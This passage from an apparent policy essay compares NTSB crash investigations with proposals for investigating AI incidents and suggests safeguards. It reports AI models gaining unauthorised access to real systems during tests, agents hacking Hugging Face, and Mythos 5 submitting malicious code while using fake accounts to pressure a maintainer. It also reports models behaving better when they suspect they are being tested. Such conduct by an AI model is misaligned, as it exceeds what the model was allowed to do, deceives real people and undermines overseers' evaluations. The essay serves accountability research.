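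In the San Antonio case, the NTSB removed the module that tracks the driver's gaze from the car, and Ford decrypted its data with a tool that is not on sale. A second module should have recorded what BlueCruise detected ahead, but it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, which meant it still had power. The NTSB never found out why the recording failed. Ford staff had also spoken to the driver about two weeks after the crash. They shared their notes with the NTSB, but the driver, through his lawyer, declined the NTSB's requests for an interview.

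Ford cooperated, but the Board still criticised it for letting brief glances at the road reset the distraction timer. The gaze data showed that in the last five seconds the driver had looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, while Ford's system rated him as attentive. As in the Tesla and Uber cases, a maker's data can be damaging to the maker. These cases don't show whether a company would be as forthcoming with data that investigators did not know existed.

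Waymo's robotaxis may make the problem harder, because they have no driver for investigators to interview. In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened a separate recall query in November covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order a recall.

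### How much the threat of expulsion is worth

The NTSB can punish a company by removing it as a party, but the investigation then loses the engineers who can explain the product. The threat of removal is therefore weakest when the NTSB depends most on the company. If only the maker can decode a module, for example, expulsion could damage the investigation more than the maker, and the maker knows this. Investigators can more easily expel a company that misbehaves when they have other ways to get the same knowledge.

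The Tesla case is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. The NTSB expelled Tesla, whose software it had needed two years earlier, and still obtained the crash data and reached a finding that Tesla would not have chosen. Tesla had reasons to keep cooperating, since it was involved in two other NTSB investigations and faced a possible subpoena.

Subpoenas can secure files and testimony, but they work best when investigators know what to ask for. They would not have helped the NTSB find Boeing's forgotten fuel-tank study during the TWA 800 investigation. They can also be slow. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB sent Google several subpoena requests for records of an internet phone number linked to the Ford driver. Google, which was not listed as a party, had supplied nothing by the time of the final report, two years after the crash. Enforcing a subpoena in court takes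 time, and engineers may still not volunteer explanations.

Public criticism may matter more to a company that needs regulators' goodwill than to one willing to quarrel with the NTSB in public. Boeing was reprimanded while senators and prosecutors were scrutinizing it, so the timing must have been unwelcome, though ABC News reported that its shares were flat before the market opened that day. Tesla responded to its expulsion by saying it would complain to Congress.

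The NTSB also penalized Tesla and Boeing mainly for talking to the public, which it can discover by reading the news. Withholding evidence is harder to detect and matters more to the findings. The two cases show that the agency will confront a large company, but they are weak evidence that it can make such a company disclose everything.

The NTSB would be in a stronger position if it could read the data itself. In 2017, after the Williston crash, it asked the Department of Transportation to define what automated cars should record, and asked NHTSA to make sure investigators could readily obtain it. By 2020 it had classed both agencies' responses as unacceptable. NHTSA later planned to consider adding automation data to its rules for crash recorders, then dropped the plan. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said automakers still "create and test to their own standards". Ford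 recorded its BlueCruise data voluntarily. After the Ford investigations, the NTSB again called for mandatory recording of crash data.

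## Proposals to include AI developers in investigations, and the safeguards they would need

Most AI developers, unlike car makers, do not face an investigator with subpoena power. People who want that to change disagree about who should run the inquiry after an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Some want the developer to investigate itself and report to a regulator. Others would include the developer in an inquiry led by a government office, or give the case to an independent agency.

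### The developer as its own investigator

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) makes the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring, responsible for investigating serious incidents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it and within 10 if someone has died. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

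The article addresses the provider's conflict of interest most directly by limiting alterations, but the provider only has to notify the authorities of them, not get their consent. Authorities can demand documents and, under stricter conditions, source code. The provider is still the first to analyze its own failure. There is little experience of how this works because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems.

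Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, under a separate duty. The Commission can evaluate these models, appoint independent experts to help with the evaluation, and fine the developers. These powers are much stronger than the NTSB's, but they belong to a regulator, so a developer has good reason to treat the Commission's questions as the start of a case against it.

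A company that investigates itself can miss incidents even when it seems to be acting in good faith. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did. In September Anthropic reported that this search had missed some relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the omission while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

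Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both corrections. But its first search was incomplete, like Boeing's search for its fuel-tank study, and an outsider could hardly have known that anything was missing.

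A developer can invite outside investigators and still control what they examine. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's own report covered the periods before and after. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful for the material they saw, but it cannot cover the weeks outside their remit. The NTSB would never let a manufacturer set the dates of an investigation.

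### A seat in a government inquiry

The proposal closest to the party system comes from the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme. In March 2026 it published a framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI products under supervision with exemptions from some rules. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that government officials, developers and industry experts would investigate incidents together, looking for root causes rather than violations. Companies in the Utah programme would sign a pledge to publish the findings, as the NTSB does.

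Michelle Sipics, who wrote the framework, told StateScoop that investigation had made aviation steadily safer and that generative AI needed the same discipline. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't explain how to stop a developer from steering the inquiry. The pledge would help, because companies would find it harder to hide an embarrassing result. StateScoop's account includes no rule that keeps developers out of the analysis or governs whom they may send.

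Utah's office would also have a conflict of interest, because it grants exemptions to companies whose tools may benefit the state and would then investigate incidents involving those tools. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid a similar problem.

### An independent agency

Dixon and Frase (2024) made an early case for a separate investigator in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Drawing on transport, health care and cybersecurity, they recommended that companies be legally required to report certain incidents to an outside body and that other parties be able to report voluntarily. An independent board would investigate significant incidents, find the root cause and make safety recommendations.

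This deals with the developer's conflict of interest by taking the investigation away from it. But the board would still need the developer's engineers and records, and the executive summary does not mention subpoenas or terms for the company's participation. A duty to report an incident is also much narrower than a duty to give investigators access to the company's files afterwards. Later work on reporting only partly fills this gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers a framework with seven dimensions for designing systems that collect information about incidents, including events that could have caused harm but did not. Such a system could help investigators find incidents to examine, but someone would still have to investigate them.

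METR has been more specific about the access investigators would need. After the Hugging Face incident, it called for independent root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder's summary, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use automated classifiers to search the training data for similar cases. For deeper inquiries, it suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the resulting model changes. Of the proposals here, METR's deals most directly with a developer's control of the evidence. METR also has an interest in the proposal, because it is one of the few organisations that would do such work.

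### When industry sits on the board

The United States has already tried putting people from industry on an investigating body. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyberattacks, and its supporters often compared it to the NTSB. The Department of Homeland Security ran the board, with a department official as chair and Heather Adkins, a Google executive, as deputy chair. Other members came from federal agencies and private security companies. Its members, including those from industry, adopted the findings and recommendations, whereas NTSB parties only help gather facts.

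The board relied on recusal to manage conflicts. When it reviewed a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China, Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, stepped aside. In its April 2024 report, the board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Industry membership clearly did not stop the board from criticising Microsoft harshly. But it left room for suspicion that members might be too severe on a competitor, and recusal removes only the conflicts that someone recognises.

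At a Senate hearing in January 2024, witnesses criticised the board's part-time membership, its ties to industry and its lack of openness about recusals. The board also had no subpoena power and depended on companies' cooperation. In July 2024, ProPublica reported that the board had never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, a Russian intrusion into federal agencies, although Biden's order had made that review its first assignment. A body whose members have commercial interests will struggle to dispel the suspicion that industry members steered it away from the case, although the missing review doesn't prove that they did.

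In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies. The department had appointed no replacements by the end of the year. Biden had created the board by executive order, so his successor could dismiss its members without congressional approval.

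### One incident, two reports

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

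UK AISI was investigating its own test, and in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, it accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had no dedicated live monitoring of the exercise, so it learned of the problem on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Some instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which affected ten of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

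Anthropic's stake was the reputation of its models. Anthropic and UK AISI published separate reports on the same day, 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two organisations worked closely and discussed their findings as they went.

This time the investigator, rather than the developer, held the main evidence. AISI had the transcripts because it had run the test, and Anthropic needed its agreement to study them. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. Only Anthropic had detailed information about how it had trained the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that, without this information, AISI's evidence about the underlying causes was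 fairly indirect.

AISI ran the replays for its report. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the system periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. Researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model resume, with software simulating the internet's replies. In separate copies of the run, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm. With 16 such additions, the model still attacked in every sample, although it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

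This finding helps AISI, because it suggests that clearer background information would not have prevented the attack. But when researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples. Although Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably present those three as a worrying failure, the other 22 suggest that an explicit prohibition, which AISI had not given, might well have stopped the original attack. Their report covers only the model's part in the incident and leaves the institute's own security to other work.

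Anthropic notes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, a practice the institute has since dropped, and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Both points are accurate, and they are also the context a developer would most want readers to have. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

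Both reports found that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models compared and that newer models behaved much better. In a wider AISI test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. XenoSpectrum reports that the two reports differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI warns that newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Anthropic's explanation favours the products it now sells, but AISI cannot refute it without the training data.

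AISI's replays were not wholly independent of the developer either. AISI used its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic created, and an Anthropic model, Opus 5, ran the 100 scenarios. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, but an outside reviewer should check, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR employee-level access to its systems and notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. An evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

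### Where the aviation parallel weakens

The main evidence in an AI incident is usually on company servers, rather than in wreckage that an investigator can seize. It consists of logs and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. AISI had its own transcripts only because it was the user. An agency investigating harm to a member of the public would normally have to ask the developer or the deployer (the business that put the model to use) for the evidence.

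The evidence can also change quickly. Carnegie Mellon University's (2026) slides for a workshop on AI incidents list data updates, retraining and responses to an incident among the points at which things can go wrong. A developer that fixes or withdraws a model may leave investigators with a different system from the one that failed. But a company can copy model weights exactly, unlike a broken valve, so preserving them should be fairly easy if someone orders it in time.

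Investigators can replay an incident with an exact copy of the model, but a model, unlike a valve on a test bench, can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its analysis of the replays because the model suspected a simulation too often. In the 100-scenario test, it stated in 89% of samples that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Even full access may not reveal a clear cause. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

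Airlines, engine makers and pilots' unions know enough about an aircraft to challenge its manufacturer. Few organised groups can challenge an AI developer in the same way. One company may train a model, host it and keep its logs, while a deployer may know little about how the model works. A rival developer has the expertise, but it may also want to play down a weakness that both companies' models have, and the first company will not want a rival to see its trade secrets. Aircraft makers have trade secrets too, so protecting them is no reason to refuse an inquiry, but a competitor that copied a model's weights would have the whole product.

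No standing US agency has powers like the NTSB's to investigate AI incidents across all industries. The NTSB can examine an AI system that drives a car but has no general authority over one that damages a company's network. AISI obtained Anthropic's help by agreement. Such arrangements depend on both sides being willing, and they are likely to be weakest when an incident most threatens the developer.

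### Safeguards

Each safeguard below addresses a problem that arose in transport investigations. "Published" means a law or a named proposal applies the safeguard to AI, and "inference" means it follows from the NTSB's experience.

| Safeguard | Problem seen in transport | Basis for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff only | A former NTSB investigator said party members prepared for lawsuits while they served | Inference | Engineers may say less without a lawyer |
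| Exclusion from the analysis | Boeing, the airline and the pilots' union each offered a cause for the USAir 427 crash that cleared its own side | Inference, though Dixon and Frase would have an independent board find the cause | Technical errors may survive unless the developer can comment on a draft |
| Preservation of logs and model versions | A module in the San Antonio Ford saved nothing about the crash | Published in part: the EU AI Act limits alterations | Storage, and longer retention of users' private data |
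| Company-wide searches | Boeing missed its military division's fuel-tank study | Inference, though Anthropic widened its own search | Staff time, computing and false alarms |
| Power to compel evidence | Boeing took two months to name everyone on its door crew | Published: the EU AI Act gives regulators such powers | Court fights and more guarded witnesses |
| Independent replays | Boeing and the NTSB simulated the same 737 upset and favoured different causes | Published: METR's proposal | Computing, secure access to models, and models that recognise tests |
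| Opposing parties, such as deployers and outside evaluators | Nobody else could easily check Uber's data on what its software had detected | Published in part: Aspen would include industry experts, and METR wants outside investigators | Leaks, delay and the expense of paying evaluators |
| Publication | Tesla told the public only about the driver's part in a crash | Published: Aspen's pledge | Exposure of trade secrets and of methods that attackers could copy |
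| Graded penalties | Expelling a party costs the NTSB its expertise, and the agency's fines are trivial | Inference | Developers may treat the inquiry as a prosecution |

Some of these safeguards would need adapting. The NTSB prefers representatives who had no direct part in the accident, but only a small team may understand how a developer trained a particular model. An investigator could interview that team as witnesses and ask the company to send other engineers as its representatives. If nobody else has the knowledge, the investigator could admit a team member as a representative and record the conflict of interest.

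Someone needs to be accountable for a company-wide search. A senior executive could certify which archives, divisions and model versions staff had searched and which they had not. Investigators could then order a second search without having to prove that anyone had lied. In the TWA 800 investigation, such a list might have shown that nobody had checked with Boeing's military division.

Penalties could start with a public warning and the loss of access to other parties' evidence, as in Boeing's case, then rise to fines large enough to deter violations, and finally to expulsion. The developer's duties to preserve evidence and answer questions should continue after expulsion. Otherwise, a company with something to hide might prefer to be expelled.
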